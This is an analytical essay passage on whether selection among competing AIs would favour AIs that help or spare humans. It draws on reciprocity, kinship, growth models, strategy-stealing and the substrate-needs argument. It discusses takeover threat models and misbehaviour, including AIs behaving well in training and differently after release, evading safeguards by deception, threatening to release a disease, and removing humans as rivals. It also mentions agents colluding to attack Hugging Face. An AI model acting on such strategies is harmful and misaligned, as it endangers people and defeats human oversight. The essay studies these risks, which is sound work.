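Reciprocity can favour cooperation only if the probability of meeting again is greater than what an AI gives up by helping, divided by what it gains from a returned favour. People will probably deal with the same AIs repeatedly, but Hendrycks worries that AIs will gain less from human favours over time. If an AI gives up 1 unit to help a person and the person can only return a favour worth 0.8, the probability would have to exceed 1.25, which is impossible. He points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens, and his slides on the subject say there is "no upside to reciprocating with humans". AI Safety Book, the website of his textbook, adds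 that AIs may prefer other AIs as partners because people take so much longer to reciprocate. If an AI thought a million times faster than people do, as Hendrycks supposes, a day's wait would give it as much thinking time as a person has in about 2,700 years.

The resources an AI needs to help people could shrink too. If answering a question takes a billionth of an AI's computing power, a very small favour in return would make it worthwhile. Hendrycks's conclusion holds only if the value of what people can offer falls faster than the amount of resources needed to help them. That seems likely for help that uses a lot of resources, such as leaving people a large share of the world's land and energy, and less likely for help that uses few.

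### Reputation

With indirect reciprocity, an AI can gain by helping someone who will never repay it, because others see the help and treat the AI better. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* uses q for the chance of knowing another individual's reputation. With the same costs and benefits as before, the condition becomes q > c/b, so others would need to know an AI's reputation more than one time in five.

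This mechanism is more promising for us, because other AIs with plenty to offer could reward an AI for cooperating with humans. Whether they would depends on their standards. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that selection in their model led to a simple norm. Helping a good individual or refusing to help a bad one earns a good reputation, and doing the opposite earns a bad one. If AIs had this norm and counted people among the good, an AI that abandoned us would lose the help of other AIs. If they judged one another only by how they treated AIs, it would keep their help. People draw similar lines, since a man may lose friends for kicking his dog but usually not for poisoning rats.

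Agents that care about others can also win competitions. Kleiman-Weiner et al. (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that values other players' payoffs to the extent that it believes they cooperate in the same way. It outcompeted existing strategies in an evolutionary contest. An AI like this would be a good partner for people who cooperated with it, but a friendly AI in the sense used here would also care about babies and people who behave badly.

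### Kinship

The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in 1964 why animals make sacrifices for their relatives. As Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, states Hamilton's rule, selection favours a cooperative behaviour if:

rb > c

Here b is the benefit to the recipient's fitness, c is the cost to the helper's fitness, and r is how closely the two are related. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane is supposed to have said that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins. Brothers have a relatedness of 1/2 and cousins 1/8, so either rescue exactly balances the loss of his own life.

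Hendrycks writes that kin selection only happens when "the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness", which is the wrong way round. Under Hamilton's rule, relatedness must be greater than the cost-benefit ratio, which *Evolution of Cooperation* writes as r > c/b. Taken literally, Hendrycks's version would predict that animals sacrifice themselves for complete strangers, since a relatedness of zero is below any ratio. This looks like a slip, because his conclusion follows from the correct rule. If people and AIs have a relatedness of zero, no benefit to us can make up for any cost to an AI.

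Identical copies of an AI have a relatedness of 1, so selection would favour their helping one another whenever the recipient gained more than the helper lost. Hendrycks expects this to make AIs nepotistic. He notes that we are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, relatedness can also arise without a family connection, through "greenbeard" mechanisms, in which carriers of a trait recognise and help one another. AIs from rival companies might come to favour each other in this way.

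Biologists still argue about how general Hamilton's rule is. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen (2025) derives a family of rules for the many ways fitness can depend on what others do. These refinements matter for predicting when AIs would help each other, but they don't make AIs related to humans.

### Groups and clusters

Group selection can favour cooperation if groups of cooperators outcompete groups of cheats. In a simple model with m groups of at most n members each, the condition is:

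b/c > 1 + n/m

If cooperation has a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, selection favours it only when the largest group size is less than four times the number of groups. A hundred groups of ten AIs would easily meet this condition. If ten companies each ran 10,000 AIs, the benefit would have to exceed 1,001 times the cost.

Even where group selection works, it favours kindness within the group. Chimpanzees help members of their own troop and attack other troops. Hendrycks argues that a group of AIs and people would lose to a group made up only of AIs unless the people contributed something, so AIs would do better on their own. The readiness to help peers that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face looks somewhat like what he fears. But nobody has shown that group selection produced this tendency, and the agents' training is a more likely source.

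Hendrycks doesn't discuss network reciprocity, in which cooperators do well by dealing mostly with other cooperators. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* explains that this differs from group selection because the clusters of cooperators don't have to compete with one another. A hospital's staff and its AIs could form such a cluster if they mostly dealt with each other. The cluster could keep cheats at a disadvantage, but if the staff had nothing to offer, its AIs would still gain more by dealing only with other AIs.

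### Partners that are not alike

Very different species cooperate without kinship. Most reef-building corals contain algae, which receive shelter and the compounds they need for photosynthesis, and give the coral as much as 90 per cent of the organic material they make. Hendrycks uses this example, but he thinks AIs would be more efficient without us, so a similar partnership would have to be imposed on them.

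In by-product mutualism, an animal acts in its own interest and its neighbours benefit without having to repay it. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse* lists by-product mutualism alongside reciprocity, kin selection and enforcement as a way for cooperation to evolve. An AI that kept a power grid running for its own computers would also keep people's lights on, but only while its needs overlapped with ours.

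Omohundro (2009), in *Creating a Cooperative Future*, sees the history of life as one of increasing cooperation, in which cells joined to form bodies, and organisms joined to form hives, tribes and countries. He also suggests that the weak could survive alongside the strong by making themselves so complex that the strong would waste resources trying to understand and compete with them, since it is usually easier to pose a hard problem than to solve one. This may work for machines that can redesign their own bodies, but it is less helpful to people, who can't. An attacker could also destroy something without understanding it.

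Laws and markets can give strangers a reason to cooperate. Suppose an AI would gain 1 unit by breaking a law and has a 10 per cent chance of being caught. Any fine above 10 units makes obedience the better choice, even if the AI will never meet its victim again. Markets punish visible faults too. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* mentions the ridicule Google faced when its image generator produced ethnically diverse Vikings. Laws and markets both depend on someone who can detect bad behaviour and impose a penalty that the AI can't escape. While people hold that power, selection could favour AIs that treat us well, whatever their motives.

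### Models of people and AIs together

Several recent models put people and AIs in one population. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026), some players offer a share of a sum and others decide the smallest share they will accept. "Samaritan" AIs always behave fairly, while the human players tend to copy whoever is doing better. Without the AIs, people would have nobody fair to copy if everyone making offers became stingy. With ten Samaritans among a hundred people, about 9 per cent of the players a person might copy would still be fair. Whether people copy them depends on how well fair players do compared with stingy ones.

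*Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* (2024) puts simple bots among people playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. The bots' effect on cooperation depends on the kinds of strategy players can use, such as whether they can cooperate partially.

These models are about how people respond to kind AIs. They can't show whether selection would keep AIs kind, because the AIs in them never change their behaviour. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (2024) comes closer to testing this. It simulates 1,024 players who choose whether to contribute to a common fund, with AI agents taking some of their places. In one version, each player inherits a setting for how often the AIs it controls cooperate, and this setting evolves. But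 the setting spreads by benefiting the player, as a company's AI might spread by benefiting the company. The model doesn't include AIs that spread on their own.

Biologists' Hawk-Dove game can model conflicts between AIs and people over a resource. Hawks fight for the resource, and doves give way. If the resource is worth 2 points and the loser of a fight loses 10, the population settles at 20 per cent hawks, because hawks do worse than doves when they are more common than that. If the loser loses less than the resource is worth, everyone becomes a hawk. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, propose this game, among others, as a tool for predicting how humans and AIs will evolve together. In a conflict between them, the game suggests that AIs would have reason to hold back only while people could still do them serious damage.

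### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks doesn't think the outcome is fixed. He proposes several safeguards and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, which block more light when stacked because their holes are in different places. If each of four safeguards missed one danger in ten and their failures were independent, all four would miss one in 10,000. But the failures may not be independent, because an AI that can use deception to get past one safeguard may be able to get past the others the same way.

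Hendrycks would start with better training objectives. One idea is a "moral parliament", in which an AI simulates delegates for different moral theories in proportion to how likely each theory is to be true. Utilitarian delegates might want to replace people with happier machines, and Kantian delegates would refuse because they think killing people is wrong. The two groups could agree to keep people alive and make them as happy as possible. This would protect us from an AI with one extreme theory, but only if the AI followed the parliament's decisions. He says an AI could behave well in training and change its behaviour after release.

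Hendrycks also suggests an artificial conscience, a separate module that examines the actions an AI is considering and removes the immoral ones. Researchers have had some success with this. A conscience would keep working when nobody was watching, provided the AI couldn't disable it. But by Hendrycks's argument, an AI with a conscience has fewer options than one without, so it should lose to rivals whose owners have removed theirs. Giving AIs better objectives has the same problem when it makes them less competitive. Both remedies therefore depend on something else to restrain the AIs that lack them.

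Other AIs could restrain those that defect. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm described how human groups band together against anyone who tries to dominate them, and Hendrycks hopes that cooperating AIs, with human help, could form a similar "AI Leviathan". It would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, and it would be a disaster if the AIs turned on us together. In the attack on Hugging Face, most of the agents in contact with one another joined in, which isn't encouraging. To keep the Leviathan loyal, Hendrycks suggests making AIs need human wellbeing in order to function or spread. He admits that this may eventually fail, because selection would favour any AI that escaped the dependence.

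Regulation addresses the competition itself, because careful companies lose less ground when every company must meet the same safety standard. Hendrycks cites aviation as a model, since deaths on US commercial flights fell by 95 per cent over two decades under strict oversight. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also proposes international agreements with verification, and possibly a single public project to develop advanced AI, similar to CERN in particle physics. These measures would affect selection most directly, because they would change which AIs spread, but they would also be the hardest to achieve, since one country that stayed outside could undercut the rest. The White House accord is voluntary and falls well short of these measures.

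### Whether replacement would be good

Some technologists think we shouldn't resist. The physicist Max Tegmark calls the view of Google's co-founder Larry Page "digital utopianism", the belief that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has said that humans won't remain "the crown of creation", and that this is fine because we are part of a grander scheme. Omohundro reports that when a speaker at a 2008 conference on general AI asked the audience whether to go "full speed ahead" even if AI were highly likely to cause human extinction, about half raised their hands.

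Hendrycks thinks many people with this view confuse evolution with progress. Selection favours whatever spreads, even if it is terrible. He points to Nazism, which spread quickly and led to the deaths of millions of the Germans it claimed to serve. Competition could also be bad for the AIs themselves. They might be locked in arms races, and any that valued beauty or friendship might lose to others that valued only their own spread. Someone who wants the universe to be full of happy digital minds therefore has a strong reason to oppose leaving the outcome to selection, and little reason to hurry. Hendrycks estimates that slowing down would mean losing at most a few galaxies a year, which is negligible compared with the risk of ruining that future altogether.

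Omohundro warns against judging our values entirely from outside. Evolution may explain why people care about children, music and peace, but that doesn't show these values are mistaken, and in his view these things "matter because they matter to us".

A better argument for replacement would be that AIs could have richer and happier lives than ours. This might be true, but anyone making the argument would have to show that AIs can have good lives at all, and that those lives would justify ending ours. AIs outcompeting us would not be evidence for either claim.

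## What friendliness costs and whether goals can stay fixed

An AI that uses resources to help people has less left for its own growth. If it competes with an AI that uses everything for growth, its share of the world's resources will shrink, even if neither attacks the other. Berglas's paperclip makers lose to their rival in the same way. The argument assumes only a difference in growth rates, not hidden motives.

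### A half-point difference in growth

Suppose two AIs start with equal resources, and an AI that reinvests all its income grows by 10 per cent a period. The friendly one gives a twentieth of its income to people, so it grows by 9.5 per cent. After n periods, its share of their combined resources is:

share = 1.095^n / (1.095^n + 1.10^n)

The share starts at 50 per cent and falls to 39 per cent after 100 periods, 9 per cent after 500 and 1 per cent after 1,000.

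After 100 periods the friendly AI is about 8,700 times its original size, and by then it gives people about 44 times as much each period as it owned at the start. Its smaller share does no harm unless the two AIs want the same things or the larger one can coerce the smaller. But land and sunlight on Earth are limited, so at least one of these conditions would probably hold before long.

The example also assumes that the friendly AI gives away a twentieth of its income however rich it becomes. Looking after a fixed number of people might cost a fixed amount, which would matter less as the AI grew. If that amount reduced the AI's growth to 9.5 per cent in the first period and never rose, the AI's share would settle at about 48.7 per cent. So the argument applies much more strongly to an AI whose giving grows in proportion to its wealth than to one that supports a stable population in comfort.

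The economist Robin Hanson gives the general version of this argument in his 2021 essay *On Evolved Values*. People may not care about evolutionary success, he says, and may just pursue the values they have with the resources they have, but they must then accept that tendencies like theirs will become a declining fraction of future behaviour. He imagines someone whose actions are spreading the colour purple. If purple doesn't help that person's other traits to reproduce, those traits will become rarer, and eventually purple will too. By this reasoning, an AI could make more people happy every year while tendencies like its own became a smaller fraction of all behaviour.

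### Growing first and spending later

The friendly AI in the example falls behind because it uses resources on its goals while it is still expanding. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about AI and the long-term future, pointed out that it could pursue those goals later. He imagined two civilisations that start spreading through space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with rich and happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could expand almost exactly as fast if they put off creating the happy lives until they had reached the most distant galaxies available.

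The Eudaimonians' self-copying probes would have to carry instructions to start creating good lives later. A probe needs an enormous store of information anyway, so Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. If there were endless empty galaxies, even this small difference in speed would eventually let the Locusts surround them. But the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach, so the race ends long before that.

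Hanson had worried that colonisers would waste most of the resources they reached, for example by dismantling whole solar systems for fuel to gain a tiny bit of speed. Shulman expected both civilisations to do some of this early on, when each new star system leads to many more. Later, with less left to reach, the Eudaimonians would stop and use what remained for good lives.

The same approach works for the two AIs. Suppose the friendly AI sets aside 1 per cent of its resources for people at the start and reinvests everything else. It then grows at 10 per cent per period, like its rival, so its share stays near 49.7 per cent however long the contest lasts. Waiting also makes the gift larger, since one unit reinvested for 100 periods becomes about 13,800.

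Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives this idea a general form. The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra mark never hurts a player. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy. Christiano's assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI (one whose goals differ from people's) could do to influence the distant future, a similarly sized group of people could do something comparable to gain about as much influence, and could decide later how to use it. If this is true, people who start with half the world's resources and have AIs that faithfully serve them can expect to shape about half the future.

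In a 2013 essay, Christiano argued that natural selection favours patience rather than selfishness. Anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive and gather resources now, whether they want to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of themselves. He thought animals look selfish because they can't plan that far ahead, so selection favours appetites that make them multiply. Humans plan further, but their children have values of their own. An AI that could plan for the distant future and give its successors exactly its own goals would have neither limitation. *Should we expect the future to be good* examines this essay and doubts that those who share our values will end up with more than their share of influence. It adds that even if they do, they may not manage to make the future go well.

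Christiano's argument doesn't show that friendly AIs are more likely to win, because a patient paperclip maker would do just as well as a patient friendly AI. If selection favours only patience, a friendly AI will keep roughly the share it starts with, so the size of that starting share matters a great deal.

### What the wait requires

Hanson accepted Shulman's point, provided the colonisers had enough foresight and self-control to compete as hard as everyone else before using what they had won. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. He seems right about the probe, but a company that sells an AI assistant on Earth wants it to be useful to customers this year. The company would replace an assistant that invested everything in its own expansion for the sake of people in the distant future. As long as people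 choose which AIs to run, a friendly AI may be unable to put off helping them.

People's impatience could also put them at a disadvantage. Christiano accepts that unaligned AIs may gain a one-time advantage because they care more about the long term than we do, but says this doesn't change the basic dynamics. Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, replied that a one-time loss could still lose us much of the universe's potential value. If people used up half their resources before they began to compete seriously, their share would start at 33 per cent instead of 50 and would stay there even if they never made another mistake.

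Dai also saw a tension between respecting users' wishes and competing well, because users will make mistakes and may not understand an unaligned AI's subtle strategies. Christiano answered that the relevant wish is a broad one, such as for the AI to gain influence that its user can apply to anything later. The AI that people use would also learn from a still smarter one, which would know everything unaligned AIs know about which resources are worth having. This would deal with Dai's worry if it worked, but someone would first have to build the smarter AI and make it trustworthy.

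Equal access to strategies also depends on timing. In the discussion of *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, one commenter thought the main reason for pessimism was that a friendly AI takes longer to build, and that a few days' head start might be enough for an unfriendly one to win. In the growth example, if the friendly AI starts ten periods late and then grows as fast as its rival, its share stays at about 28 per cent. An AI that started on time but gave people a twentieth of its income would take about 209 periods to fall to that share. On these figures, a developer who cares about friendliness should worry more about finishing late than about the cost of being generous afterwards.

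A ruthless AI may also have options that a friendly one can't copy. It could release, or threaten to release, a disease that kills people but doesn't affect computers. A friendly AI couldn't make the same threat without threatening the people it wants to protect, and it has to defend them as well as itself. Growing as fast as its rival wouldn't remove this disadvantage. If in every period the rival had a 1 per cent chance of finding an attack that its opponent couldn't survive, the friendly AI would have only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 periods. When a reader asked Shulman whether colonised star systems could be defended, he answered that the distances between stars are very large, but rival AIs on Earth wouldn't have that protection.

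Shulman's probes can put off welfare for billions of years because they carry instructions and no passengers, whereas people alive today need food now. If keeping them alive takes a small, fixed amount of resources, a friendly AI can provide it and reinvest the rest. But in the early stages, when the AI is small, even that could take much of its income, and its rivals might want the farmland. An AI that let everyone die and created happy people a million years later would have followed Shulman's strategy exactly, but hardly anyone alive now would call it friendly.

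Dai suggested that researchers try to make the strategy-stealing assumption true rather than take it for granted. If that proved too hard, he thought it would make more sense to seek a large enough advantage to prevent unaligned AIs from arising, or to get the world's governments to work together to prevent them.

### Keeping a goal while everything else changes

Suppose a friendly AI can afford to wait. It must still want to help people when the wait is over.

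Most goals give an agent a reason to protect them, as the goal of playing chess did for Omohundro's robot. A commenter on Berglas's post inferred that an AI would spend resources guarding itself against value drift and would destroy AIs with competing goals while they were young. The commenter thought that any sufficiently intelligent agent would clearly guard itself in this way, although humans generally don't.

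Another participant thought it "almost self-evident" that AIs whose values drift would have the advantage. Such an AI could make many copies of itself with slightly different values, and the copies whose values suited the circumstances would spread. An AI with fixed values would be like a species that had stopped evolving while its rivals kept changing. On this view, a friendly AI is at a disadvantage because it has to prevent any drift.

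The best answer in the thread was that an AI can adapt what it does without changing what it wants. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would adopt any behaviour that it saw would lead to more of them, even imitating an AI with drifting values. Similarly, a shopkeeper can change her stock, her prices and the town she works in while still wanting a good life for her children. Survival can require a new final goal only if the old one rules out some useful behaviour. A friendly AI's goal does rule out some, such as letting people starve to save money. But refusing to do these things is again a disadvantage of being friendly, not evidence that the AI's values will drift.

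The answer assumes that an AI that wants to keep its goal can do so, but another commenter pointed out that wanting to doesn't make it able to. When an AI redesigns itself, a less capable mind has to predict what a more capable one will want. If each redesign has a 1 per cent chance of changing the goal without the AI noticing, and a changed goal never changes back, the original goal has about a 13 per cent chance of surviving 200 redesigns. For a 90 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 redesigns, the risk per redesign would have to be below about one in 9,500.

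Computers are good at keeping the risk of accidental data corruption that low. Shulman noted that they can compare several copies of the same information and use error-correcting codes, which make accidental changes far rarer than mutations in DNA. Suppose an AI stores its goal in three places, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of corruption, and goes by the majority. The chance that the majority is wrong is then about three in a million. But this protects only the stored text. If the AI comes to understand the word "person" differently, as Taylor's argument about concepts suggests it might, all three copies will still agree, and the AI will act on the new meaning.

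An AI with several goals could keep all of them and still drift, if the weight it gives each one changes. A participant in the thread imagined an AI that wants paperclips now, more paperclips later and a variety of paperclips, and asked which it should favour when they conflict. A friendly AI would presumably care about people's comfort and their freedom, among other things. Over many redesigns it might give comfort so much weight that it kept everyone safe indoors, while sincerely reporting that it still valued both.

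The case for constant drift is therefore weaker than its supporters think, but an AI trying to preserve its goal has to check its successors carefully. These checks take time, and a rival that isn't trying to preserve its goal can skip them. Whether a friendly AI has time for them depends on how close its competitors are.

### One dominant AI

A friendly AI with no competitors could take as long as it liked over the checks. *What is a singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) defines a singleton as a world order in which a single decision-making body has the final say. It could be an AI, a world government or a group of allied powers. According to Bostrom, a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and a good one could solve coordination problems that may be insoluble in a world with many independent powers.

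He had already applied the idea to selection in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), which describes how competition among future minds might favour those that had given up everything that makes life worth living, perhaps even consciousness, because such things take up time and resources. He argued that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which kinds of mind do best. In the growth example, a singleton could tax the ruthless AI a twentieth of its income, so that both AIs grew at 9.5 per cent and the friendly one kept its half. A singleton could also forbid AIs that care only about growth.

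A singleton would do this only if it had the right goals. Ending the competition makes a friendly AI's position much safer while its goals hold. But if a singleton's goals were bad from the start, or went bad later, no rival would be strong enough to correct it.

Berglas doubted that a single AI would stay unified, because any part that began to improve itself would come to dominate the rest. This would do no harm if that part shared the goal of the whole, and a superintelligence could monitor its parts, as the immune system monitors the body for abnormal cells. Some people expect that sufficiently rational parts with different goals would agree on a joint policy and act as one agent, because they would all lose by fighting.

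Distance makes Berglas's doubt more serious. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years, so an AI spread across many stars couldn't settle disputes between its parts quickly. To act alike, the parts would each have to keep the same goal. So a singleton on that scale would need to preserve its goals reliably, just as a friendly AI among rivals does, although it would have more time to get this right.

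Competition could also end without a singleton. Many powers might agree to limits that each could verify, or defence might become so much easier than attack that a slower-growing AI could keep what it had. Either outcome would protect the friendly AI's holdings even if its share of the total kept falling.

### Machinery and the conditions it needs

The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who has restated Landry's work for a wider audience, think that none of this would save us. They argue that the machinery's physical needs make it dangerous, whatever goal it starts with. *The Control Problem*, which Ellen published in June 2023, asks whether controlling such machinery might be impossible, and holds that no method exists to contain its worldwide effects safely. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of a dialogue by Landry called "No People as Pets",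 goes further, claiming that keeping such an AI aligned from outside is strictly impossible in the long term and that using one will eventually end all carbon-based life on Earth.

Ellen calls the process substrate-needs convergence. Unlike instrumental convergence, it doesn't depend on an AI working anything out. It concerns AIs that can maintain and reproduce all their own hardware. The argument, which *The convergent dynamic we missed* also makes, runs roughly as follows:

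1. Such an AI consists of a huge and changing population of parts, from pieces of code to chips, factories and mines.
2. Every part affects its surroundings in ways that nobody planned, and some of these effects help parts of that kind to last or multiply.
3. Parts with such effects become more common, whatever the AI as a whole intends.
4. No control system can detect and correct all the effects, because there are too many of them and they interact with the whole outside world.
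5. The conditions that suit the parts would kill us. Making computer chips takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals, and machines run best where it is cold and there is little water or oxygen.
6. The surroundings will therefore shift, through a great many small changes, towards conditions in which people can't live.

A data centre could help make the planet colder and drier without wanting to, just as birds' ancestors evolved feathers without planning to.

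The argument depends on what the AI is made of. If companies bred living creatures to do the work of advanced AI, the argument would apply only to a limited extent, if at all, because such creatures would need much the same air and water as we do.

### Whether the impossibility has been shown

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* summarises the argument, and Ellen helped to edit it for accuracy. Its author takes no position on whether the argument is true, but reports becoming less sceptical after understanding it better. Others thought the argument described a valuable scenario but didn't find it convincing as a proof. One reader who debated it with Ellen at length praised it for considering the AI's lasting physical needs as well as its goals, but said that calling the outcome logically inevitable weakened the case.

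This reader first asked why the machines would have to ruin the Earth when they had the rest of the solar system. Ellen replied that a population of machines wouldn't collectively decide to leave, just as an invasive species in Australia wouldn't decide to move to another island. Some machines might leave, but others would stay because staying took fewer resources, and a few decades of their activity would be enough to end human civilisation.

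The reader then asked why we can toilet-train a child but couldn't train a machine civilisation to stay off the Earth. Ellen answered that a child depends on adults, descends from people who evolved to heed their elders, and can do only local damage. Self-sufficient machines would not depend on us, and any harm they did would reach the whole planet. The reader accepted that AIs lack this evolutionary history, but replied that alignment research aims to design into them what evolution gave children. Domesticated animals may go feral within a few generations, but a superintelligence might resist such changes so well that we wouldn't expect a failure even over geological time.

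The argument seems to have a serious gap. Ellen's reasons explain why an AI wouldn't come to respect human needs by accident, but they don't show that an AI designed to respect them must eventually stop. Ellen responds that any correction inside the machinery has to work faster than the selection of its parts, and he doubts that it can. He could be right, but he doesn't estimate either speed.

The claim that no control system could keep up also assumes that the system must track more than human survival requires. A friendly AI wouldn't need to follow every effect of every chip, just as a thermostat doesn't follow every molecule in a room. It would need to keep a manageable number of things within limits, such as the temperature, the oxygen in the air and the level of various poisons. Some of these change slowly. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, so machines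 that used up ten billion tonnes a year would take about 1,200 years to remove 1% of it. A new poison could build up much faster, and perhaps nobody would think to measure it until people fell ill. Defenders of the argument can also say that the monitoring equipment is made of the same sort of parts and is subject to the same selection. But the AI could replace faulty monitors, and would have a strong reason to if it cared about people.

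There have been plans to formalise the argument mathematically with the researcher Anders Sandberg. One critic predicted that the result would resemble Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. The critic thought such a theorem would be only slightly relevant because its assumptions would be too strong. A designer only has to build one program whose behaviour is predictable enough, not judge every possible program. The critic also wanted people to stop accepting an informal argument as a proof just because it is presented as one.

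Ellen complained that readers kept replacing his premises with their own, and asked them to check his premises and steps one at a time. He had a point, because the suggestion about the solar system treats the machines as a single agent that makes choices, and he denies that they are one. When the reader said that his considerations showed at most that the problem was unsolvable in practice, Ellen answered that this would be reason enough to do everything possible to restrict companies' development of AI. But showing that a problem is unsolvable in practice takes evidence about what engineers, and AIs working for them, could achieve, and neither Landry nor Ellen has much.

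## Whether an advanced AI would have reason to keep humans alive

An advanced AI could value people for their own sake, need them as a means to something else, have no interest in them, or find them in its way. Most people who expect AI to cause human extinction imagine an AI that doesn't care what happens to humans. Landry and Ellen instead fear machinery that would make the Earth unlivable even if the AI controlling it meant well.

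### The four cases

An AI that valued people for their own sake would have a reason to protect them however powerful it became, and more power would make it better at protecting them. But it might not want very many of them. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car. The remaining horses exist because some people enjoy having them.

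An AI that needed people would keep them alive as long as their work was worth more to it than their upkeep. Every AI depends on people today, because people run the power stations, the mines and the chip factories. This protection weakens as AIs learn to do the work themselves.

An AI with no interest in people would neither protect nor attack them. While it was small, most people would survive without noticing it. But as its industry grew, it would use more land and energy, and people would die as a side effect, much as ants die when someone lays a patio.

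People would be in an AI's way if they could switch it off, build a rival, or hold on to something it wanted. A weak AI would have the most to fear from people but couldn't remove them, while an overwhelmingly strong one could do so easily but would have little to fear. The danger that an AI would remove people for being in its way is probably greatest between these extremes, when it could win a fight but wasn't sure it would.

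These cases can overlap. An AI that both needed engineers and feared them might keep them alive under guard.

### When an AI stops needing people

If AIs killed everyone today, the power would soon go off and the AIs would stop running. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026) therefore thinks AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they could cause complete extinction, and expects that milestone to come late. The speaker also suggests forecasting weaker milestones, based on how many people a given population of AIs needs and whether those people need expertise or can just follow the AIs' directions.

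The weaker milestones matter because AIs' dependence on humans would stop protecting most people long before it stopped protecting the species. If AIs needed ten million technicians, they would have no use for about 799 in every 800 people. If the AIs could also tell anyone what to do through an earpiece, they could replace any technician who refused to work.

Forecasts of how soon AIs could do without humans vary widely. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* quotes Ajeya Cotra's view that a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch calls this kind of claim bold and argues that people should think harder about what it takes to build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun. If Epoch's caution is right, AIs might be much smarter than people for years while still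 relying on human factories. But an AI with no concern for people could use those years to build robots, and would have strong reason to behave well in the meantime.

### Why indifference could be enough

Muehlhauser and Bostrom expect almost any AI to want our resources, and such an AI could kill us without hating us. They quote Yudkowsky's remark that the AI neither loves nor hates you, but can use your atoms for something else. Soares describes several ways this could happen.

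An AI could burn living things for fuel. Soares recalls, without having rechecked it, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. He adds that an AI could take both the biosphere and the Sun. But by his figure, all life on Earth holds less energy than the Sun gives off in half a thousandth of a second. The biosphere would therefore be useful to an AI that was just starting to expand, but would hardly matter to one that already had a Dyson sphere.

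People could also die as a side effect of industry. Soares points out that if an AI enclosed the Sun, the Earth would freeze. Christiano replied that he thought it much more plausible that rapid industrialisation would wreck the climate first. Waste heat alone could do this. People now use about 20 trillion watts, roughly one six-thousandth of the power that the Earth absorbs from the Sun. If industry on the ground doubled its energy use every year, after about 13 years it would give off as much heat as the planet absorbs, and the Earth would be something like 50°C hotter.

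The other reason Soares gives for an AI to kill humans is to remove possible rivals. People who had just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a real threat to the first. He thinks that taking us apart would be easier than watching everyone closely enough to prevent this. A commenter disagreed, arguing that several superintelligent AI guards for every human would use little energy compared with the human body. Christiano likewise thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from people using much less than a trillionth of its resources. So the motive to remove rivals, like the motive to use the biosphere's energy, is strongest early on, when the AI has little to spare.

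Hardly any of these writers dispute that everyone would die if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive to keep people alive. Ryan Greenblatt agrees, although he thinks extinction is unlikely even if AIs take over. He and Soares disagree about how likely an AI is to lack such a motive.

### Trade with something stronger

The simplest motive would be profit. The principle of comparative advantage holds that a country gains from trade even if its neighbour is worse at making everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. IC² Institute's *Will AI Really Replace Our Jobs?* quotes the economist Noah Smith, who accepts that AI may become better than people at every task but still thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the vast majority of people will have well-paid work.

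Yudkowsky illustrates comparative advantage with two imaginary countries in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. If each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns and they don't trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

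Both countries gain from trade, but the example assumes that the Sylvanians go on existing. If Freedonia could seize their land, and the land would support the same number of Freedonian workers, those workers could make about 58 hot dogs and 58 buns in the 50 hours that Sylvania needed to feed itself. Trade saves Freedonia one hour of work, whereas seizing the land gives it another 50 hours of work. Comparative advantage shows that both countries do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, but whether trade is better for Freedonia than conquest depends on how hard the weaker side can fight.

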